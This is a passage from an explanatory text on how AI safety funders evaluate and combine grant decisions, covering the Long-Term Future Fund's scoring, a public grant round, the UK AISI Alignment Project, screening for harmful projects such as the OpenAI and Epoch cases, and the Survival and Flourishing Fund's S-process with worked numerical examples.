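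Maya's investigator would consider the possible benefits, the drawbacks and the cost, sometimes with help from outside advisers, then score the application from −5 to +5. Zero meant the grant would do as much good as burning the money, and a negative score meant the project would do harm even if it cost nothing. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold.

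Suppose the investigator scored Maya's application 3.4 and a second manager scored it 2.0, for an average of 2.7. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August. Her application would have succeeded in June and failed in August. The fund had raised its threshold because good applications had increased while donations had fallen. It wanted $5 million for the next six months and had about $1 million in reserves and promised donations. A rejection in August was therefore weak evidence of whether Maya's project was worth doing.

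Managers also used the scale differently. One reported giving a low positive score to projects that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote that opinion. Another gave such projects a negative score but offered to change it if others felt strongly. The two managers could therefore hold the same opinion of a project and produce opposite decisions. If two colleagues each gave 4.0, a third score of +1 would bring the average to 3.0, enough for a grant in August 2023, but a score of −1 would bring it to 2.3, which was too low.

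Often there was little to average. Bergal wrote that by default only one manager examined an application, and the chair then reviewed it. She said the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine." A former manager replied that busy part-timers had a lot of power and little supervision, and that they moved money mainly within existing social circles.

The fund's last managers still preferred part-time grantmakers. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the Long-Term Future Fund's departing lead argues that people who spend most of their time doing research or running organizations judge such work better than full-time grantmakers, who rarely understand any area deeply. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has chosen a full-time team. Someone who works on safety tests could probably judge Maya's plan better than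 a generalist, but is also more likely to be a friend of her mentor.

Applicants seldom learn why they were rejected. *David Kristoffersson's quick takes* accepts that funders can't write to everyone and asks them to share statistics instead. The Long-Term Future Fund did something similar by publishing disguised versions of promising projects it had turned down. One was a $25,000 request from a former machine learning engineer to continue research on a chess-playing language model.

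### What counts without an institution

Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who has joined reading groups on catastrophic risks and has above-average but not exceptional ability. The applicant's mentor, a fairly prominent researcher, is excited about the project, but the fund's managers are not. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score a little below 2.5.

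A better record of past work would raise that score. The fund gave $50,000 to John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, in 2021 and listed the grant among the round's most exciting. People starting out have little to show, so managers also look for unusual talent or dedication. They have to judge applicants' research taste too, meaning their sense of which problems matter and which approaches might work. When a mentor likes a project and the managers don't, the disagreement is usually about taste, and the managers had the final word under the fund's scoring.

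A mentor can also tell a researcher early that an idea is wrong or that someone has already tried it. A reader asked whether three people who would fail individually might succeed if they applied as a group. A grantmaker doubted it, unless the group had better mentors or could show that its members kept one another on track, but added that working alone is unpleasant in many ways, so a group might help for reasons that are hard to identify in advance. An applicant with neither a mentor nor colleagues therefore needs another plan, such as posting drafts for criticism or agreeing on a date to stop if the first experiments fail.

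Evidence of deceit or recklessness counted against an applicant, as did rumors too weak to investigate formally. Caution is reasonable when a project might do harm, a risk funders screen for separately. But an applicant can't respond to a rumor she never hears, and she has no employer to speak for her.

Some grants mainly fund a career trial. Suppose a fund gives ten people $40,000 each to try alignment research for six months, and one turns out to be very good at it. The fund has paid $400,000 to find that researcher. If such people have a 50% chance of entering the field anyway, each additional researcher costs $800,000 on average. The other nine trials may still be worth something if they show people early that the work doesn't suit them. That depends on an honest assessment at the end, and a grantee who wants a second grant has a reason to describe weak results as promising.

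One of the fund's fictional applicants, a computer science PhD, had already had such a trial, a grant from the fund to learn about machine learning safety "without substantial results." The applicant now wanted $85,000 for a year of work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems. The fund would have approved this only under its old threshold of 2.0. It was willing to fund a second trial after a failed first one, but it gave priority to stronger applicants.

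### How much to pay one person

The fund sorted its examples by how much it would need to raise over six months before it could afford them. The yearly rates in this table are each grant's amount divided by its length in years.

| Fictional applicant | Grant | Months | Yearly rate | Fund's six-month budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior contractor at a leading safety institution | $40,000 | 4 | $120,000 | $100,000 |
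| Theoretical computer science PhD in a cheap area | $55,000 | 12 | $55,000 | $100,000 |
| Machine learning PhD with a new way to interpret models | $120,000 | 12 | $120,000 | $1 million |
| Physics PhD student moving into AI safety | $7,500 | 4 | $22,500 | $1 million |
| Maya | $75,000 | 9 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Junior software engineer continuing alignment research | $40,000 | 6 | $80,000 | $10 million |

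Experience and local living costs probably explain much of the variation, and some grants cover training or equipment as well as pay. Independent researchers also usually have to pay taxes and insurance that an employer would otherwise handle. Because managers considered cost, a larger request could lower an applicant's score, but an applicant who asked for too little might have to stop before finishing the work.

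The fund's departing lead said that grants to individuals were among those that took disproportionate time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, so he had begun to limit what he would consider. The Transformative AI Fund still accepts individuals and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. It has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, with the first due before the end of 2026.

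### Public applications at grantmaking.ai

In the summer of 2026, grantmaking.ai, a website that lists AI safety projects for donors, tried a more public process. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, paid for a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, set out the terms:

- Applicants needed no legal entity. Most of each application was public, though people could keep sensitive details private.
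- The reviewers were Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a mentoring program for new safety researchers; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster who has given away more than $1.5 million.
- Anyone could comment. The organizers set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to grant to projects of their choice.
- People who applied by July 13 got priority, and the organizers aimed to decide by July 28.
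- Successful applicants had to publish a short progress update every quarter.

The remaining $900,000 could pay for between 18 of the largest grants and 180 of the smallest. One volunteer with a full-time job commented that $5,000 would be no use to someone who needed enough money to quit their job, and proposed pledges that would take effect only if other donors filled the gap. Brooks suggested that applicants instead request the full amount as a minimum. If someone needs $30,000 to leave a job for six months, the funder then has to pay all of it or nothing.

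*We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) explains that the organizers wanted public reviews because every new donor repeats the same basic research, while experienced grantmakers share their opinions in private. Public comments could also help unknown people show good judgement and eventually get their own budgets. For this round, though, the organizers chose three reviewers with established reputations, all of whom were already regrantors at Manifund.

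When a reader asked about the downsides, the team listed poor reviews that help harmful projects, applicants competing for popularity, and damage from public criticism. Public criticism is a greater risk for individuals than for organizations, because a harsh comment about a researcher's proposal might be the first thing a future employer finds when searching for their name.

Another commenter, Ethan Cole, worried about herding, in which reviewers follow the first few comments or a well-known name instead of judging for themselves. If three reviewers each independently make the right decision 70% of the time, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time. If two of them copy the first, the group is still right only 70% of the time, but a donor sees three people in agreement and may feel more confident.

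Discussion can also help, because a commenter who has worked with an applicant may know something that none of the reviewers do. Cole therefore suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately, then recording how they changed after the discussion. Brooks agreed with the concern. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

The prize for commenters could reduce or increase herding. If the organizers reward people who find overlooked projects, commenters have a reason to disagree with the crowd. If they reward comments that match the reviewers' decisions, commenters will do better by guessing what the reviewers think.

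The organizers do not appear to have published the round's results by early December 2026. A list of grants would not settle the dispute about herding, because nobody collected independent scores to compare with the later ones. The team had planned to grant about $1 million a month if the first round went well. Lightcone Commons, the new shared platform for funders, now also draws on applications from grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so one proposal can reach several funders.

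### Formal review at the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a grant program run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), works more like a government research council. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, team capability and "actionability," and chose 101 applicants to write full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed these proposals in depth, and 60 received grants.

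Applicants to AISI's *The Alignment Project* first submitted a short expression of interest, and the timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist. About seven in eight applicants were rejected at this stage. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with a research sponsor, and around 60% of these teams received funding. The sponsor's help probably benefits good researchers who write poor applications, but it makes the final proposal weaker evidence of what the team could have planned alone.

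The program funds projects of £50,000 to £1 million and covers all eligible costs. Maya's $75,000 request would be just above the minimum. The program's guidance mentions independent researchers among possible applicants, but AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* says the money goes to a host organization. She would therefore need an institution willing to receive it.

AISI funded at most 7.5% of its applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 16% of 211 applications in 2020 and 30% of 878 in the year to March 2023, when its average grant was $34,600. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6%, for a program that is not limited to AI. The program turned down some good ideas because its evaluators couldn't examine them deeply enough, had conflicts of interest or had run out of money. These rates depend heavily on who applies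 and how much money is available, so a lower rate doesn't show that a funder chooses better.

Formal review also leaves a lot to chance. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) analyzed 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. The average correlation between two reviewers' scores was only 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship). If reviewers' errors are independent, the average score from three reviewers would correlate at about 0.49 with the average from another three. Raising that to 0.8 would take about 13 reviewers in each group, which is hard to justify for a grant the size of Maya's.

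Language models might provide some of those extra opinions cheaply. The best model Yusuf tested had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, nearly as high as the reviewers' average correlation with one another. It was a small open-weight model, much less capable than the best models available in late 2026.

Members of the councils' final panels agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.38. But they often read the same reviewers' reports before scoring, so some of that agreement may come from the herding that worried Cole.

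## Screening out projects that could do harm

A project meant to reduce AI risk may increase it, so AI safety funders can't assume, as a research council usually can, that the worst result of a grant is wasted money.

### How a safety grant can make things worse

The most debated harm is capabilities acceleration, where safety work has the side effect of making AI systems more powerful sooner. Some safety methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also improve AI products, and a hard new test of a model's abilities gives AI companies a target to train towards.

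A safety project can do harm by speeding up AI progress, which leaves less time to prepare. Funders expect to give AI safety about $1.8 billion in 2026, or $5 million a day. If a $1 million project brought dangerous AI one day closer, the field would lose a day's work, and the project would have to do about five times as much good per dollar as average safety spending to make up for that loss. Nobody can measure an effect of one day, so evaluators ask easier questions, such as whether companies would soon have developed the project's method anyway.

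Safety grants can do harm in other ways. A training program may teach people skills that they take to an AI developer. Tidewater, the invented charity that tests whether models can help build biological weapons, could spread dangerous information by publishing its questions with the correct answers. A combative campaigner may put off legislators whom other groups need to persuade. A weak group can crowd out a better one if donors think somebody is already doing the job.

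A small chance of serious harm can outweigh a much larger chance of success. Suppose a project has a 25% chance of doing 10 units of good, a 5% chance of doing 60 units of harm, and otherwise no effect. The expected good is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 and the expected harm is 0.05 × 60 = 3, so the project's expected value is −0.5. If the chance of harm were 3%, the expected value would be +0.7, but few evaluators can tell 3% from 5% for a project unlike any they have seen before.

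### Checks before a grant

Funders often start by asking what could go wrong with a project. Coefficient Giving considers whether applicants understand their project's risks, and Longview's investigators write down the best case against each grant. But applicants have a reason to play down the dangers, and a funder's staff may not know the subject well enough to notice.

Outside experts can help grantmakers assess proposals in unfamiliar fields. In 2023 Linch Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund described an academic's proposal in a field that none of the fund's managers knew. Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighboring field, who said the supposedly new line of research was common. Another application had plenty of buzzwords and a few endorsements, but Zhang and colleagues could not see how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research, and the fund rejected it.

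If a project's results could be dangerous, a funder can require someone to review them before publication. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a similar step by a group of scientific journals, which began screening papers for possible misuse after two studies that some people thought could help make bioweapons. A grant condition is harder to enforce once the researcher has the money and the results.

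Funds can also let managers vote against a project. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, so a project with one score of −5 would need five scores of +4 to reach a threshold of 2.5. A true veto would let one manager stop the grant no matter how many colleagues supported it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A rejected applicant can try other funders and needs only one to say yes, so the funder who most overrates a harmful project decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even if every funder cares only about the common good and none is biased towards saying yes.

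In their model, each funder's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If a project's true value is −1, each funder has a 16% chance of thinking it does good. With *N* funders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*. The table compares this with the chance that most of the funders make the mistake.

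| Independent funders | At least one favors the harmful project | A majority favors it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 1% |

Vetoes create the opposite problem. If a project's true value is +1 and all five funders must agree to it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly block it.

Funders can reduce the curse by sharing their evidence or by accepting a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimate of a project's value before funding it. A funder's decision to give makes a difference only when all the others decline, so the funder should ask what the project is probably worth in that case. If the true values of projects also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best cutoff for the estimate is 0.54 with two funders and 1 with four.

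AI safety funders are less independent than the funders in the model. They know one another and often rely on the same advisers, so nine funders may make only three or four separate judgements. This weakens the curse but makes them more likely to all miss the same danger.

### Projects that other funders have rejected

Donors who choose among projects that still need money face a related problem, adverse selection. Suppose half of 100 projects are good, and an experienced funder funds 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. That leaves 10 good projects and 40 bad ones, so a donor who picks one at random has a 20% chance of finding a good one. If the funder had time to examine only half of the 100, the chance would be 40%.

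*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* calls adverse selection "extremely important" and gives a general rule that if you rate a project more highly than your peers do, it is probably worse than you think.

Zhang's examples, with details changed to protect the applicants, show what a new donor may not know:

- One applicant sounded promising but had produced no results from an earlier grant and had not explained why.
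- Another funder privately reported serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field.
- A manager had heard rumors about an applicant. Zhang investigated and found enough problems with the person's character or integrity to turn the application down. Zhang's examples of such problems included plagiarism and faked data.
- Several donors had paid for projects because they were confident the Long-Term Future Fund would do so and they could move faster. The fund had already rejected some of these projects.

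Other funders or private donors later supported many of the projects Zhang described. The fund kept its reasons private because some depended on confidential information and because public criticism could discourage applicants. Writing up a rejection also takes time, and other funders may copy the decision without thinking.

A rejected project isn't necessarily bad. Zhang had minor concerns about one applicant, but another funder paid before Zhang had finished checking. As far as Zhang could tell, none of the concerns came true. Zhang said the most common reason for rejection in the examples was mediocre results from an earlier grant, which wastes money but usually does no other harm.

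Donors can ask applicants who has turned them down and then ask those funders why. Zhang found that other funders often didn't think to do this. This check matters most for large grants to organizations, because one person with a small grant can usually do less damage, and other funders are less likely to have noticed them.

### The grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing AI. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

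Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organizations that might build AI capable of transforming the world. Open Philanthropy thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and preparation for future policy problems.

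Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In its published reasons, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the grant might speed up AI development. It said it would consider renewing the grant based on whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping OpenAI become one.

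Critics soon questioned the price. A commenter on *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* said they would be pleasantly surprised to learn that the grant had rescued a good safety program that was hard to fund, but that Open Philanthropy's stated reasons would then have been a gross misrepresentation.

Later critics worried more that the grant had helped OpenAI move faster. In a forum discussion, a participant from the funder's side, who had reread old messages and talked to Karnofsky, said OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. The participant thought it would probably have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner, and hoped the grant had slowed AI development.

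Another commenter compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. With these illustrative figures, a $30 million grant would pay for 30 draws, which alone give a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. If OpenAI could already afford 200 draws, the grant would raise the chance only from 87% to 90%. The smaller effect is more plausible because OpenAI's original funders had promised up to $1 billion.

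OpenAI gave up a board seat, which may suggest that the money was hard to replace. The funder's side replied that young organizations routinely offer seats to major backers, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join without pressing for the money. Their account makes a large acceleration less likely, but they have an interest in defending the grant.

The benefits are even harder to check. The participant from the funder's side said Karnofsky had pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Another commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying the grant had led to good changes that she couldn't describe because of confidentiality agreements. One critic wanted outsiders to reassess the major decisions of everyone involved, including Karnofsky and Christiano.

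Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within several months. They left years after the grant's three-year term ended, so their departure is weak evidence about Karnofsky's work on the board. It counts against the idea that the partnership had a lasting effect on the company's priorities.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

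Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI and builds tests of what models can do. Open Philanthropy provided much of its funding. In April 2025, Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu left with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all labor.

Mechanize sells training environments to the leading AI companies. In each environment, a model attempts a task such as fixing a program, and software grades the result so that the model can learn from it. Building an environment resembles building a test, except that the aim is to improve the model. Fortune reported that Mechanize's launch led people on social media to question Epoch's integrity.

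On the Effective Altruism Forum, critics objected that money meant for safety had supported people who were now trying to speed up AI. Another critic blamed Open Philanthropy for funding organizations that mostly produce difficult tests, because AI companies could use them as targets. One commenter asked whether Epoch owed donors a refund. In early 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so it might have spent safety donors' money after its leaders' views changed.

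Defenders replied that Epoch had delivered the AI research it promised, and that the three founders had long been openly skeptical of the usual arguments about AI risk. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he had helped start Epoch to learn more about AI and its risks, and had grown less worried as he did. He supported faster AI development overall, but said his staff held a range of views and that people who feared AI also relied on Epoch's work. He stayed at Epoch, which still publishes research useful for policy. For example, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, pointed to trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips had been smuggled to China through Malaysia.

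Google's deal with Mechanize weakens another argument some defenders made, that the company was too small to matter because most ambitious startups fail. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors had valued Mechanize at $500 million, and that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of its staff and license its technology. Google has since completed the hiring deal, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), and Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August. The price suggests that Google expected the team to improve its models. But the three founders might have done similar work without joining Epoch.

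The case also shows that a funder can screen for the wrong risk. When Epoch launched, a commenter worried that its publications would make people more excited about building larger models. Checking every paper for that risk would not have alerted a funder that staff might leave to build training environments.

Some commenters concluded that funders should look at the views of an organization's leaders as well as its proposal. This check might have warned Open Philanthropy about Epoch, but it could also discourage researchers from saying that they have become less worried about AI. Funders need to hear from those researchers if they are right.

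### Too lax or too timid?

People who think screening is too lax point out that one of the field's most experienced funders backed both OpenAI and Epoch, and that a mistake may be impossible to undo. A startup investor can lose only the money invested, but a safety grant can harm people who had no part in the decision. Impact markets raise the same concern because investors may profit from successes without paying for harm.

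*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the opposite case, arguing that people already face strong pressure to conform and that many who ignored it did great good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The essay argues that anyone who wants to stop a project should name the specific harm it could do, because a general rule against acting alone would slow progress in almost every field. Bostrom and colleagues concede that such a rule might not have improved history overall, though they suspect people remember the successes better than the failures. One reader replied that past inventions mostly changed when things happened, but new ones could end human history.

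A commenter from Manifund explained the disagreement with numbers. Suppose that out of 100 projects, one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing. Funding them all does a net 600 units of good. A screen that stops three of the harmful projects prevents 300 units of harm, but isn't worth using if it has more than a 30% chance of stopping the best one. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all does a net 1,000 units of harm, and careful screening matters much more.

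The commenter thought the first case was more realistic, and that the best projects often look unimpressive at first. That may be true of small research grants, but it is a riskier assumption for a grant that helps build an AI company or pays for a national political campaign, because one failure could outweigh many successes. Funders therefore have good reason to screen these grants more strictly than a grant that covers a new researcher's salary for six months.

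Lightcone Commons, which uses an algorithm to combine evaluators' rankings, doesn't let funders or evaluators block one another's grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, wants people with strongly opposed views to be able to criticize one another's plans and still share the cost of projects they agree on. He may refuse to send a particular grant through the platform's own nonprofit or company, but the funder can still pay the grantee directly.

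The platform tries to persuade funders instead. Evaluators can comment on one another's reasoning, and in future rounds they will be able to see widely shared comments about an applicant from earlier rounds. This should help with adverse selection, but evaluators can still limit sensitive concerns to a smaller group, so a new funder may not see the most serious ones.

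## Combining several evaluators by algorithm

A fund with several evaluators needs a way to turn their opinions into grants. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly directs Jaan Tallinn's money, gives each evaluator a share of the budget and uses an algorithm to spend the shares in turns. SFF calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process," because the funder and the evaluators can simulate how changing their valuations would change the grants. SFF's twelve rounds from 2019 to 2025 directed about $146 million, based on its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its 2025 results.

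### From application to grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules for 2026 and its description of an earlier round (2023) give the main steps:

1. An organization applies. SFF accepts charities and companies, but an individual needs a charity to act as host.
2. The application also serves as a request for a speculation grant, a fast grant by one person with a set budget. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks these people, whom SFF calls speculators. Most successful applicants have the money within a month.
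3. A speculation grant guarantees a place in the next full round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had one. An evaluator can add others, but this is rare.
4. The evaluators, called recommenders, skim all the applications with speculation grants and investigate some of them more closely.
5. For each applicant they evaluate, recommenders enter a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. They discuss the applicants and adjust their curves.
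6. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar.
7. The algorithm goes round the recommenders in turn. At each turn it assigns some of a recommender's money to the applicant where that person thinks the next dollar would do the most good.
8. The funder makes any final changes, and SFF publishes the recommended grants.

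When a round ends, SFF repays speculators for grants that the recommenders also supported. Speculators who chose well, in the recommenders' view, therefore have more to give next time.

Speculators and recommenders sometimes disagree sharply. In 2024 one or more speculators gave $480,000 to a lab at the Australian National University that studies ethics and AI, and the full round then recommended only $32,000. The $448,000 difference was more than half of all the money that speculators gave beyond what the recommenders supported that year. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures whether the speculators overpaid or saw something that the recommenders missed.

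### A round with two recommenders

Suppose Tidewater, Northgate and Saltmarsh, the invented groups from earlier sections, apply to a round with two recommenders, Ada and Ben. Each recommender has $300,000 to direct and rates from 0 to 10 how much good each successive $100,000 would do.

| Recommender | Applicant | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Tidewater | 9 | 7 | 4 |
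| Ada | Northgate | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Ada | Saltmarsh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | Tidewater | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | Northgate | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | Saltmarsh | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The algorithm then takes turns, moving $100,000 each time:

| Turn | Recommender | Value of the next $100,000 to Tidewater, Northgate, Saltmarsh | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | 9, 8, 0 | Tidewater |
| 2 | Ben | 5, 5, 8 | Saltmarsh |
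| 3 | Ada | 7, 8, 0 | Northgate |
| 4 | Ben | 5, 3, 7 | Saltmarsh |
| 5 | Ada | 7, 5, 0 | Tidewater |
| 6 | Ben | 4, 3, 2 | Tidewater |

Tidewater receives $300,000, Saltmarsh $200,000 and Northgate $100,000. Ben's value for Tidewater drops from 6 to 5 before his first turn because Ada has already supplied the first $100,000. This keeps the recommenders from funding the same part of a budget twice.

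Saltmarsh gets $200,000 even though Ada thinks it is worthless. If the fund averaged the two recommenders' values and paid for the six blocks with the highest averages, Saltmarsh would get only $100,000 and Northgate would get $200,000.

Suppose the funder trusts Ada more and moves $100,000 from Ben's share to hers. Ben loses his last turn, which went to Tidewater, and Ada spends the money on Northgate. Saltmarsh still gets $200,000 because it is Ben's favorite and his remaining money goes there. To reduce that grant, the funder would have to cut Ben's share to $100,000 or less, or change the result by hand.

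### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

In 2024 and 2025, SFF split each year's twelve recommenders into three tracks, with six on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. Freedom Track recommenders look for uses of AI that protect people from concentrated power, and Fairness Track recommenders look for ways AI could help disadvantaged people. All twelve could evaluate any eligible application. Six recommenders stayed anonymous in 2024 and three in 2025.

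The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 11.78 | 14.97 |
| Freedom Track | 3.29 | 13.99 |
| Fairness Track | 2.26 | 1.80 |
| Synthetic mean recommender | 1.69 | 3.58 |
| Total recommended | 19.01 | 34.33 |
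| SFF's estimate before the round | 5–15 | 10–20 |
| Part offered as matching pledges | Not yet available | 9.71 |

The synthetic mean recommender is a simulated participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. It helps applicants that many recommenders consider good but few put first. For example, the safety research group FAR.AI received $919,000 in 2025, including $676,000 from the synthetic mean recommender.

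In 2025, the Freedom Track's three recommenders directed almost as much money as the Main Track's six, and more than three times the top of SFF's estimate for their track. The track's subject explains little of this, because applications that targeted only freedom received $1.11 million, while those that targeted neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million from all the recommenders together. The Freedom Track's total mostly reflects how much the funder valued what the three recommenders wanted to fund.

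Every SFF round since late 2022 has given out more than the top of its estimated range. The funder sees what another dollar would buy before deciding the total, so a strong set of applicants can attract more money. But applicants can't plan around a known budget.

### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began offering some of its money as matching pledges, which applicants could request in place of all or part of an ordinary grant. If SFF pledges $300,000 at three to one, it gives the group $3 for every $1 from other donors, so the group must raise $100,000 to collect the full amount. The group must raise $300,000 if the match is one to one, and $600,000 if SFF gives 50 cents per dollar.

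SFF wants groups to find more donors and depend less on any one funder. Its algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted a pledge, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. The boost is fair if the pledge brings in new donations, but it could also reward a group for donations it would have received anyway.

With a matching pledge, a donor's gift can bring in extra money, but only if the group would otherwise fail to claim the full match. Of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) $1.61 million award, $1.39 million was in matching pledges. If other donors were going to give enough to claim all of that, one more gift would not have released any more of Tallinn's money.

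### One strong advocate can be enough

Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second round of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, he emphasized that a single strong advocate can secure a grant, as Ben did for Saltmarsh. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core process has stayed the same since then, apart from a preliminary evaluation of applications.

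The published results are consistent with his observation. In 2025 the Freedom Track supplied 97% of MIRI's award and 99% of the $1.01 million for PIBBSS, a research group now called Principles of Intelligence. The Main Track's six recommenders together supplied $46,000 to MIRI and $12,000 to PIBBSS. These figures show the support of one small track, though, not of individual recommenders, whose contributions SFF doesn't publish.

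Awards can change a lot from year to year. MIRI's was about 30 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. The Center for AI Safety's fell from $1.15 million to $289,000, even though the total for all applicants rose by 81%. Some of this variation may be sensible, since groups' plans and needs change. But SFF warns applicants that its recommenders change each round and may have different opinions. No recommender is responsible for following a group from one year to the next.

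In the S-process, a recommender who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it but cannot take money away from it. This makes the process vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse. The funder can guard against this when making the final adjustment, but only if the funder hears the objection and has time to consider it.

Defenders of the S-process say its aim is diversity of judgement. Oliver Habryka, who helped build it, says Tallinn recruits people he respects who see the world differently and gives them a lot of freedom. The grants have ranged from AI safety research to longevity research and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers. No one knows which approach to AI risk will work, so a committee that funds only what its members agree on may miss the approach that works.

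An example shows when this argument holds. Suppose one of two theories about AI risk is true, but nobody knows which. Each theory has an advocate with a favorite project, which will do 10 units of good if the theory is true and none if it is false. A compromise project will do 4 units either way. Funding both favorites does 10 units of good, while funding two compromise projects does 8. But if the advocates overrate their favorites, and the one based on the true theory would do only 7 units, the two compromise projects are better. The case for the S-process therefore depends on recommenders judging projects well within their own theories, even if some of the theories are wrong.

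### Too many applications, too little time

Mowshowitz also thought in 2021 that the recommenders had too little time for the sums involved. They had four meetings lasting hours, talked separately with one another and some of the applicants, and spent many more hours reading. He felt this was a lot of work but still far less than $9.6 million deserved.

In 2026, besides three smaller rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, SFF ran a main round with about 200 applications, up from about 120 in 2025. It told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. If all twelve had worked exactly 30 hours and held no meetings, each application would have received 1.8 hours of attention from all of them combined. Mowshowitz, who has served four times, has consistently spent more than the suggested 30 hours, sometimes several times more. He said that nobody could keep that many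 applications in mind and that the process was "clearly breaking down."

Another 2026 recommender, whom commenters call Zach, was more critical in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF had asked recommenders to spend one hour scoring their interest in 150 to 200 applications, which allows 18 to 24 seconds for each. Zach thought he had read none of the applications in full. He also complained that the software sometimes deleted his work, that he had little information about what other funders would pay for, and that decisions came five months after the deadline.

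Zach's most important complaint was that some recommenders' curves did not represent their views. One experienced recommender had entered values that fell to zero by $1.7 million for every applicant, and changed some of them after Zach objected. A recommender who thought this might refer to them said the original values made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism. Zach suspected that matching pledges caused more such errors, because several people had probably left the settings at their defaults. Errors like these can lead to poor grants even if the algorithm combines judgements fairly.

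Ethan, who runs the company that operates SFF, corrected some of Zach's account. Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and could divide up the detailed work. The software kept a record of every edit, so Zach could recover his lost notes. Ethan also pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, which reduced the wait for many groups. Zach had wanted a shorter application form, but Ethan expected that to attract careless applications that would take attention away from serious ones.

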